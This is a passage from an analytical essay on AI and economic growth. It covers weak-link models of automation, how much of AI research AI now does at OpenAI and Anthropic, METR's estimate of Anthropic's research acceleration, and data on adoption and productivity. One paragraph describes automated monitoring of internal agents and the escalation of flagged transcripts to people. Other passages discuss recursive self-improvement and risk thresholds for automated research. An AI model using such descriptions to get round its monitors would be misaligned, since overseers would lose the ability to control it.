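| Nearly everything (95%) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The estimated gain depends heavily on σ, which Jones and Tonetti have changed between drafts. MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* quotes an earlier draft that used 0.5 for the cognitive example, which gave a gain of 50%. The March 2026 draft uses 0.3. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog reply to a later draft, gives 0.2, which would reduce the gain to 11%.

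Spread over ten years, even a 19% gain would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, as much as information technology contributed at its peak in the late 1990s. But the gain is a one-time increase, so the extra growth would stop after those ten years.

The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the workers whom machines replace did no other work. If they instead moved to the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%, with σ at 0.3 and the same amount of capital. Many would be worse at their new jobs, at least at first, so the true figure is probably between 19% and 48% if 0.3 is the right value for σ.

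Natural resources could also be a weak link. Land and minerals account for less than 5% of income, which Trammell and Korinek gave as a reason not to expect resources to stop growth soon. But if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between resources and everything else were 0.3, even infinite productivity at everything else would multiply output by only about 3.6. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in about five years. Better technology can also get more out of the same land and minerals, which would raise the limit.

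### Whether σ is really that low

Most estimates of σ come from studies of how firms replace labour with capital when wages rise or machines get cheaper. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that found an average elasticity of 0.3, and more recent studies that found values between 0.4 and 0.7. These studies also capture firms moving new tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits on σ. That is reasonable, but an upper limit of 0.7 still allows values well above 0.3.

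One objection is that these estimates describe how firms replaced workers with earlier machines. AI might let firms redesign work so that they no longer need the scarce task. A restaurant, for example, might let customers order from their phones instead of hiring more waiters.

Jones and Tonetti can reply that their model already accounts for this as automation rather than as a higher σ. They treat "till the soil" as a single task that farmers first did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Ordering by phone is likewise a new way to do an old task.

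They can also point to computers, whose price fell by far more than the prices in most studies of σ. If the price of an input halves and σ is 0.3, firms buy only about 23% more of it and so spend less on it, whereas they would spend more if σ were above 1. Income from computers and related equipment was about 3.7% of US business income before the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and 4.3% at its height, but only 3.0% in recent figures. Firms were moving new tasks to computers throughout this period, which should have raised the share, so the fall is fairly good evidence that σ is below 1.

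It is weaker evidence about the exact value. Computers are also only one input, and the figures predate most spending on AI data centres.

### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti wanted to base their forecast on how automation has affected growth so far. In their model, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker.

Automation therefore adds nothing to productivity on the day it happens. A firm that replaces a clerk who costs $50,000 a year with a machine that costs the same saves nothing in the first year. But if the machine improves by 4% a year and the clerk would not have, the same work costs half as much after about 18 years.

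The growth of total factor productivity is then

baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' lead)

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks each year than people do at theirs. The baseline covers people's own improvement and every other source of productivity. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti put the baseline at −0.1% a year, capital's share at 35% and the machines' lead at 3.6 percentage points. Together, these figures imply growth close to the actual rate of 1.2% a year.

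If the baseline is about zero, people have hardly become better at individual tasks since 1950. Jones and Tonetti defend this by asking how much better a graduate today would be at writing an essay without a computer than a graduate in 1950. The official figures also count the effect of more schooling separately.

To calculate the baseline, they needed to know how many tasks firms had automated, which no official statistics measure. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches for sources and writes reports, to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry. Each task had to exist in 1950 as well as today, and people had to be able to do it in principle. They then asked how far firms had automated each task in each decade and averaged the answers. For private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over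 about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". Reliable records of who or what did each task in 1950 are scarce, so the answers are hard to check. As of the March draft, the two had not repeated the exercise enough times to give a margin of error.

They used these figures to estimate what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while the machines they already used kept improving. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. Better machines would have made the automated tasks ever cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% in 1950 to almost nothing by 2023, so further improvement in those machines would have hardly mattered. Capital's actual share in 2023 was 42%.

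In practice, inventors would have put less effort into machines that nobody could use for new tasks, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge. The 87% is also sensitive to their other assumptions:

| Assumption | Baseline (% a year) | Machines' lead (points a year) | Productivity growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1 | 0.1 | not given |

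A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen. For all three values of σ, more than half of productivity growth depended on automating new tasks. But if ChatGPT overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead almost disappears, and nearly all the growth could have come from other sources. The historical result therefore depends more on ChatGPT's answers than on σ.

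The estimates have also moved between drafts. The January draft by Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at 5 points or more, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, says that automation accounted for around half of past growth. I trust any particular percentage much less than the finding that machines improve faster than people.

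### Two possible futures

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti added an idea production function with β set to 3, so new ideas improve machines and better machines help produce ideas. They then simulated two futures from 2020.

In the scenario described as a continuation of the past, machines everywhere keep their lead of 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.

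The other future breaks with the past, because machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones now calls this future "Moore's Law Everywhere". His May 2026 slides show higher growth rates than the March draft, and in the later draft that Bayesian Investor discusses, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

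In the second simulated future, growth is already 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual US rate. It is therefore safer to read 2060 as 40 years after machines everywhere start to improve the way computers do, which they have not yet done.

Jones and Tonetti simulated each future under three assumptions about how many tasks will still need people in the long run. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth may be fast for a time but ends up at about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the middle case, the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and growth depends on how fast it shrinks.

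In the first future, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures during this century whether some tasks would always need humans.

### Weak links inside research

Jones and Tonetti cite *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a 2025 paper by another economist, Benjamin Jones, which also works from cost shares but applies them to research. He suggests that bottlenecks within research could limit AI's effect on growth even when AI is automating research.

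Under this formula, with σ at 0.5 and everything else unchanged, research effort doubles if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up half the cost of research. With β at 3, technology then ends up only about 26% more advanced than it would have been. If machines take over 90% of research by cost, effort rises tenfold and technology ends up a little more than twice as advanced. With σ at 0.3, taking over the same 90% would leave technology only about 39% more advanced. The weak links limit the gain in effort, and the extra effort then achieves less because ideas get harder to find.

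These figures hold only if researchers don't move to the remaining tasks. When they do, the gain is larger, which is why automating half of the tasks quadrupled research effort in the earlier example based on Aghion, Jones and Jones.

Some research tasks also take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, including eight years of trials in patients. If AI did the rest instantly, each drug would still take eight years. A company with enough patients and money could run many more trials at once, so the number of new drugs per year might rise greatly. The eight years would limit progress much more in a field where each discovery depends on the result of the last trial.

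The simulations by Jones and Tonetti assume that inventing ideas takes the same mix of tasks as producing goods, so machines take over research and ordinary work at the same pace. They therefore can't rule out the scenarios that worry people most about AI, in which software research is automated years before nursing or building work. The model does suggest, though, that an explosion in software alone would raise national income less than one might expect.

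### How fast machines could take over the rest

People who expect explosive growth often accept the mathematics of weak links but think the weak links will not last long. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that σ stops mattering once no essential task needs human labour, and that general-purpose robots will bring this about near the end of the 2020s. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that could stay with people for several decades, including calming a confused patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any such task that growth depends on.

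A fair objection to Jones and Tonetti's evidence is that their data on most industries end in 2017, so the data could hardly show the effects of recent AI. Earlier machines also did one job each, while an AI system can apply what it learns from one task to another.

There is less evidence about physical work. The post relies mainly on METR's time horizons, which come from tasks done on a computer, and claims that the same trend will apply to robots. It cites some research on robot dexterity and describes the remaining problems as ordinary engineering. Even if they are, solving them could take a long time. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US military's research agency held races for driverless vehicles in 2005.

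The disagreement is large. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81% of tasks in 2023. To reach 99% by 2030, machines would have to take over about 34% of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly eight times as fast as in the computer industry and 20 times as fast as in the economy as a whole. That would be unprecedented, but Tadepalli's estimate for AI research is even higher, at more than two-thirds a year. If that estimate is even roughly right, the historical rate of automation is a poor guide to AI research, though it might still be a good guide to how fast work in kindergartens will be automated.

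The 13% threshold from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues doesn't answer the objection about weak links, because it assumes an elasticity of 1.

Jones and Tonetti's own model contains a better answer. When the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero, the strength of the feedback between ideas, machines and output is approximately

(h + x / (1 − σ)) / g

where h is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if the result is above 1. Jones and Tonetti set h at 0.5% and g at 3%. With σ at 0.3, the threshold for x is then 1.75% a year, just above the 1.7% they estimate for the US economy since 1950. Even with σ at zero, the lowest possible value, the threshold would be only 2.5%, well below the 4% they use for the computer industry.

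In this model, a low σ can't prevent an explosion if automation continues at the computer industry's pace and machines can eventually do every task. That supports the view that the speed of automation matters more than σ in the long run. Weak links still determine the delay before the explosion, which is long at 40 years.

The formula also makes the calmer future look less certain, because small errors in the measured speed of automation lead to very different long-run forecasts. A fuller calculation for the first future gives a feedback strength of 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually settle at 19% a year. The economy would approach that rate so slowly that growth would still be only 2.5% in 2075. With a feedback strength of 0.9, the eventual rate would be 9%. If automation were half as fast as ChatGPT reported and nothing else changed, the eventual rate would be about 1.3%,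 lower than today's growth rate.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps differ largely because economists regard weak links as serious constraints. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) similarly found in a survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that experts' forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

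Jones and Tonetti can also point to jobs that survived the automation of their best-known task. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

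Economists can compare these forecasts before 2060 by measuring automation directly. If machines keep taking over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, people will do about 17% of all tasks in 2030, down from 19% in 2023. If Bayesian Investor is right, hardly any tasks that matter for growth will need people by then.

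## How much of the work of invention AI does now

AI companies have started to measure how much of their own research AI does. Their figures are the most detailed evidence on whether people are still the source of invention. But the figures cover only AI research, and most come from companies that sell the systems they are measuring.

Invention involves choosing a problem, finding a solution, testing it and judging the result. Suppose a researcher at an AI company notices that a model stops following its instructions during long tasks, and decides that this is worth fixing. She thinks of a change to the training data, then trains several small models with and without it. Finally, she judges whether the difference is real and big enough to justify changing the company's next large model. AI may be excellent at one of these steps and poor at another, so a single figure for how much "research"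 it does would hide the difference.

### Writing code and running experiments

AI does the most work at the testing stage. OpenAI's researchers give much of this work to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in mid-August agents in its research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Before June, people worked more hours than the agents. The median researcher now uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the tenth who use it most each use more than $7,000 worth.

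These figures measure how much OpenAI uses agents, and that use could rise a lot without much more research getting done. An agent may spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or on something nobody needed. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the 3.1 workdays measure the work handed to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since its records began in January 2025, but they had much more computing power by then.

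Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This detail is smaller but more persuasive, because researchers would be unlikely to have stopped coming if the agents' help were useless.

Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. The gain in output could be much smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of research. If coding is half of research and the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else is 1, eight times as much code raises output about 2.8 times. If the agents also use twice as many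 lines as a person would for the same job, output only doubles. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

### How closely people supervise the work

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

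AI agents need a lot of direction. Between January and July, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents needed more steering on more complex tasks, so they probably needed it even more often on tasks lasting days.

OpenAI found that agents' success rates generally rose over those months. However, it counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and it used an AI system to classify them. It is often hard to tell whether open-ended research succeeded, so the figures probably leave out some of the hardest work, which would make the success rates too high. On the other hand, if researchers now give the agents harder tasks, the rates understate how much the agents have improved.

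Anthropic publishes a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

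Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated on roughly another two-thirds, which put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above. None of the measured areas had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 would require an AI system to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

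Work at AL4 still takes some of a person's time, so the 26% isn't the share of research that no longer needs people. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculated that growth could explode once machines did about 17% of software and hardware research, but they meant tasks that machines do instead of people. Anthropic therefore hasn't necessarily passed any such threshold.

The rise from under 1% may also exaggerate how much Claude improved. If much of the work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of all the work up to that level. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to do the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

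The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd that extrapolates the index. In it, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The mid-2027 forecast is a reasonable extrapolation from a short record. The end-of-year forecast assumes that work will move from AL4 to AL5 about as easily as it moved from AL3 to AL4. There are no data on that step because no work has reached AL5 yet.

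### Finding a solution

AI is already good at finding solutions when a computer can check them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose programs, an automatic test scores each one, and the models then try to improve on the best. Its developers reported advances on problems in mathematics and computing. In other projects, developers reported that agents beat human experts at making a small language model train faster and found better ways to use a weak model to train a stronger one.

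OpenAI also said in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, in which OpenAI describes the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this.

Much research can't be scored automatically. Somebody has to decide which explanations are worth testing and what evidence would settle the question. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do that, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the answers. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The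 researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections. The authors gave one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence and found the writing dense. The best mark was 3 out of 4, for one paper's originality.

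The agents started well, understanding the questions and proposing approaches much like those the authors had chosen. They then rejected these ideas after testing them on small datasets they put together by hand or generated artificially. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though their papers hadn't met their own standard.

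The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. AI could therefore recognise much of what was wrong with the papers. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings, when they should have designed better experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them, and may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Blind review would avoid this, but it is unreliable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results imply that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. In one fully reported case, developers submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored high enough for acceptance.

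Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, helped run the study, and the result suits their view. But other researchers did the grading, and the scores were not close to a pass. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. AI companies have since built more capable models, so the result is better evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026 than of what they can do now.

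### Choosing the problem and judging the result

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a question, so they didn't test whether AI can choose one. OpenAI and Anthropic say people still choose the questions. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what its agents write, but this is weak evidence by itself, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out.

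Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress with an employee's career. New employees fix a fault somebody else has described. More experienced employees get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the approach themselves. The most senior decide what their team should build next. Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse than people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

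Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than its researchers 64% of the time, but these decisions were about the next step in debugging sessions, not about which problems to work on. Anthropic also selected moments when the person's choice had obvious room for improvement, so a colleague of equal ability would probably also do better than the original choice in more than half of these cases. The increase from 51%, Claude's figure in November 2025, is more informative because the same selection should have affected both figures.

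As agents produce more results, judging them has become more of a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits how fast Anthropic can work. If a piece of software took four days to write and one to review, writing it instantly would make the whole job only five times as fast.

AI could take over the reviewing as well, and at Anthropic it already does most of the checking for dangerous behaviour. In August about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and only about 50 of those reach a person. But the companies' figures provide much less evidence that AI can judge whether a research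 finding is true and worth building on.

### How much faster AI research has become

This use of agents would matter little for growth if AI research hadn't sped up, but Anthropic's own estimates suggest that it has. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and at 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

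The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

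METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's research pace has doubled and that estimate is right, the company would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be making its research about two-thirds faster.

The doubling comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but that doesn't account for disagreement over how to do the calculation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. One explanation METR offers for the lower figure is that Anthropic's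 earlier models may have been scored too low, which would make the later progress look faster than it was.

The tasks in the index are also easy to check. AI is best at improving models on such tasks, so progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check. METR adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make progress since then look better by comparison.

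Much of the acceleration is also visible only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. As thezvi concedes, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October.

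Outsiders can't check most of METR's case because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. METR reached its own conclusions and took no payment, though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models. Its estimate is therefore better evidence than a company's own claim, but weaker than a study whose data anyone can examine.

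Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions, and noted that people are bad at estimating such gains.

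Even if the employees were right, research effort would have risen only about 2.3 times, assuming, as before, that labour makes up a third of it. That is quite close to METR's estimate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning about automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

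Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that little came from work AI did entirely by itself. This is roughly what the research-tool view predicts. METR saw some signs that independent work by AI would soon matter more. It also found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident and had changed its mind several times. Anthropic removed much of the analysis behind this finding. The finding matters more for the break view than the doubling does, because a bottleneck could prevent the loop from ever sustaining itself.

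### The evidence at each step

The division of labour in AI research in late 2026 looks roughly like this:

| Step | What AI does | What developers report about their own systems | What outsiders have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Little | People set priorities at OpenAI; Claude is much worse than people at choosing goals | Not tested by Kirgis and colleagues, who supplied the questions |
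| Finding a solution | A lot where a computer can check the answer | Agents beat experts on some scored tasks | Agents proposed sensible approaches to two open questions but made little progress on either |
| Running the tests | Most of the coding, usually under supervision | Agents at OpenAI run for 3.1 workdays per human workday; over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed human help | Agents did all the engineering for two papers unaided |
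| Judging the result | Some checking | People decide which results to pursue; human review of code is a bottleneck at Anthropic | AI reviewers noticed many faults, but agents didn't correct them |

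## Whether AI is spreading and raising productivity like earlier technologies

Most of the economy lies outside AI companies, so faster research at Anthropic is only weak evidence about growth elsewhere. For that, economists look at how widely people use AI, how much an hour of work produces, what firms invest in, and how income divides between workers and the owners of capital. The three views predict different things:

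| View and period | Adoption | Productivity | Investment | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity view, over several decades | Fast for simple uses, slow where firms have to reorganise | Little change or a dip, then a temporary rise of a point or two a year at most | An early boom in equipment, then spending on reorganisation | Little lasting change |
| Research-tool view, over several decades | Fastest where firms do research | A gradual rise as new inventions spread | More computing and equipment for each researcher | Little change outside research |
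| Break view, after human-level AI arrives | Depends mainly on the supply of machines | The growth rate itself may keep rising | A growing share goes to machines that replace people | Rises, perhaps towards 100% |

The break view's predictions have no date because they apply only once human-level AI exists. But if machines replace people gradually, some of these figures should start to change before then.

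### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a "singularity" in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He used the term for economic growth that accelerates without limit, and counted the singularity as having arrived once growth passes 20% a year.

Nordhaus first looked at consumer spending. If people spend a larger share of their income on computing as it gets cheaper, the fastest-improving industry becomes a bigger part of the economy and average growth rises. If they spend a smaller share, slow-improving industries such as hairdressing come to dominate and average growth falls. Nordhaus compared 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929 and found that those with the fastest-falling prices slightly lost share, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information services were an exception, since their prices fell and their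 share rose. Even a clear shift in spending toward products with fast-falling prices would only have meant faster growth, not unlimited growth.

The other six tests are about production. In Nordhaus's model, the number of workers is constant, and technology makes information capital, such as computers and software, 10% more productive every year. If the elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital is 1.25, firms keep shifting towards information capital, and growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also soar, because total income grows faster than workers' share of it shrinks. If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share of income shrinks, and growth in output per person fades away.

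| Test | Why it would be a sign | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Scarce workers would not hold output back | Unclear; close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | A singularity is an acceleration of growth | No; 1% a year in 2000–2014, far below the 1950s peak |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Machines would do more of the work | Yes; about half a point a year since 2000 |
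| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Firms would accumulate better and better machines | No; the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Firms would buy mostly what improves fastest | Yes, but slowly |
| Productivity is speeding up outside information technology | Improvements in computers that statisticians miss would appear as efficiency gains among their users | No, up to 2014 |

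Nordhaus then extrapolated the two positive trends. In his model, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, which at the recent pace would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate. The published version, Nordhaus (2021), also examined wages and the price of capital. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the published paper, reports that two of the paper's seven tests were positive and that both implied a singularity more than 100 years away.

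One participant in that discussion objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very particular model of technological change. His dates are also weak because he projects a steady trend, while a singularity is by definition an acceleration. At a steady 0.47 points a year, capital's share would take 85 years to rise from 40% to 80%, but only 28 years if that pace doubled every ten years.

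Later estimates collected by Jones and Tonetti suggest an elasticity below 1, which weakens the case for a singularity on the first test. Productivity growth has picked up since 2023, though only to about its pace in the late 1990s. Recent models still assume that capital earns about 40% of income, so there is no sign of a jump in capital's share. Data centre construction has probably raised information capital's share of all capital. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) puts the cost of the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion. But a few years of heavy investment would also fit the early boom that the continuity view predicts.

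### How fast people and firms are adopting AI

Individuals took up AI quickly. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) cite a Gallup survey in which half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, though only 13% used it daily. In a Pew survey from September 2025, 21% of workers used it for at least some of their work.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that this share rose to about 22% by July 2026 on the same question, which is broader than the one the Bureau used to ask. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031. But the rise may not be steady, since Baily and colleagues give roughly 17% for March.

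McKinsey's surveys give much higher figures, including 88% in November 2025, because large corporations make up much of the sample. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The theory of co-invention predicts the gap between workers and firms, since an accounting firm, for example, has to decide who checks a chatbot's work and who is responsible for its mistakes.

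AI seems to be gaining users faster than computers did. Only about 10% of the world's businesses used computers two decades after the first microprocessor, while 22% of US firms used AI less than four years after ChatGPT. But AI adoption would look much slower if measured from when deep learning began to spread, after 2009.

Comparing the spread of AI with that of electricity depends on how adoption is measured. The usual figures for electricity measure how much of a factory's power came from electric motors, whereas a firm counts as an AI user even if it uses AI for very little. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, allows a closer comparison by estimating how much work is done with AI. It estimates that in mid-2026 AI was in significant use on tasks making up 14% of US work, and that firms used it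 about one time in ten when they did those tasks. That comes to 1.4% of all work.

AI may still be at about the stage electricity had reached by 1899, when electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for US factory machinery, though AI reached that stage much sooner. Korinek and colleagues' figure of 1.4% is probably too low, because they relied partly on late-2025 data about one AI system, Claude, and counted help with a task as only half a use.

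### From faster coding to national productivity

AI's effects should appear first in software, because programmers adopted it early. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If coding were a quarter of the work of releasing software, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and the other work were 1, a 180% rise in coding would raise releases by about 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so the extra software may not have been worth much to users.

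Across the whole economy, US output per hour grew by 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group. The average of 2.4% equals the pace of 1996–2001, when computers were having their largest effect. Quarterly figures are less reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but by only 1.9% over the year to that quarter. It grew by 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, and by 1.4%, presumably at an annual rate, in the second quarter.

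Economists disagree about how much of the recent productivity growth to credit to AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) sees signs of a lasting change, with AI as one possible cause among several. *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a commentary from the investment firm GSFM, attributes most of the growth to weak hiring and to spending on AI equipment. Building a data centre adds a lot to output but needs few workers, so output per hour rises even if nobody has used the AI inside it yet. ColoradoBiz reports that economists gave a similar explanation for the jump in productivity in late 2025.

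A rough calculation supports GSFM. By a result known as Hulten's theorem, a new technology raises total factor productivity by approximately

(share of costs affected) × (average cost saving)

AI is used in about 1.4% of work, and labour earns about 60% of income, so AI affects about 0.8% of costs. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI makes this work 35% to 57% more productive, which cuts its cost by roughly a quarter to a third. That would raise productivity by only 0.2% to 0.3%, whereas output per hour rose by more than 7% between 2022 and 2025. The fastest growth also came in 2024, before many firms had adopted AI. Unmeasured investment, as in the productivity J-curve, could hide some of AI's benefits, but that would make it harder to credit AI with the measured growth.

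### Why two forecasts from one formula differ tenfold

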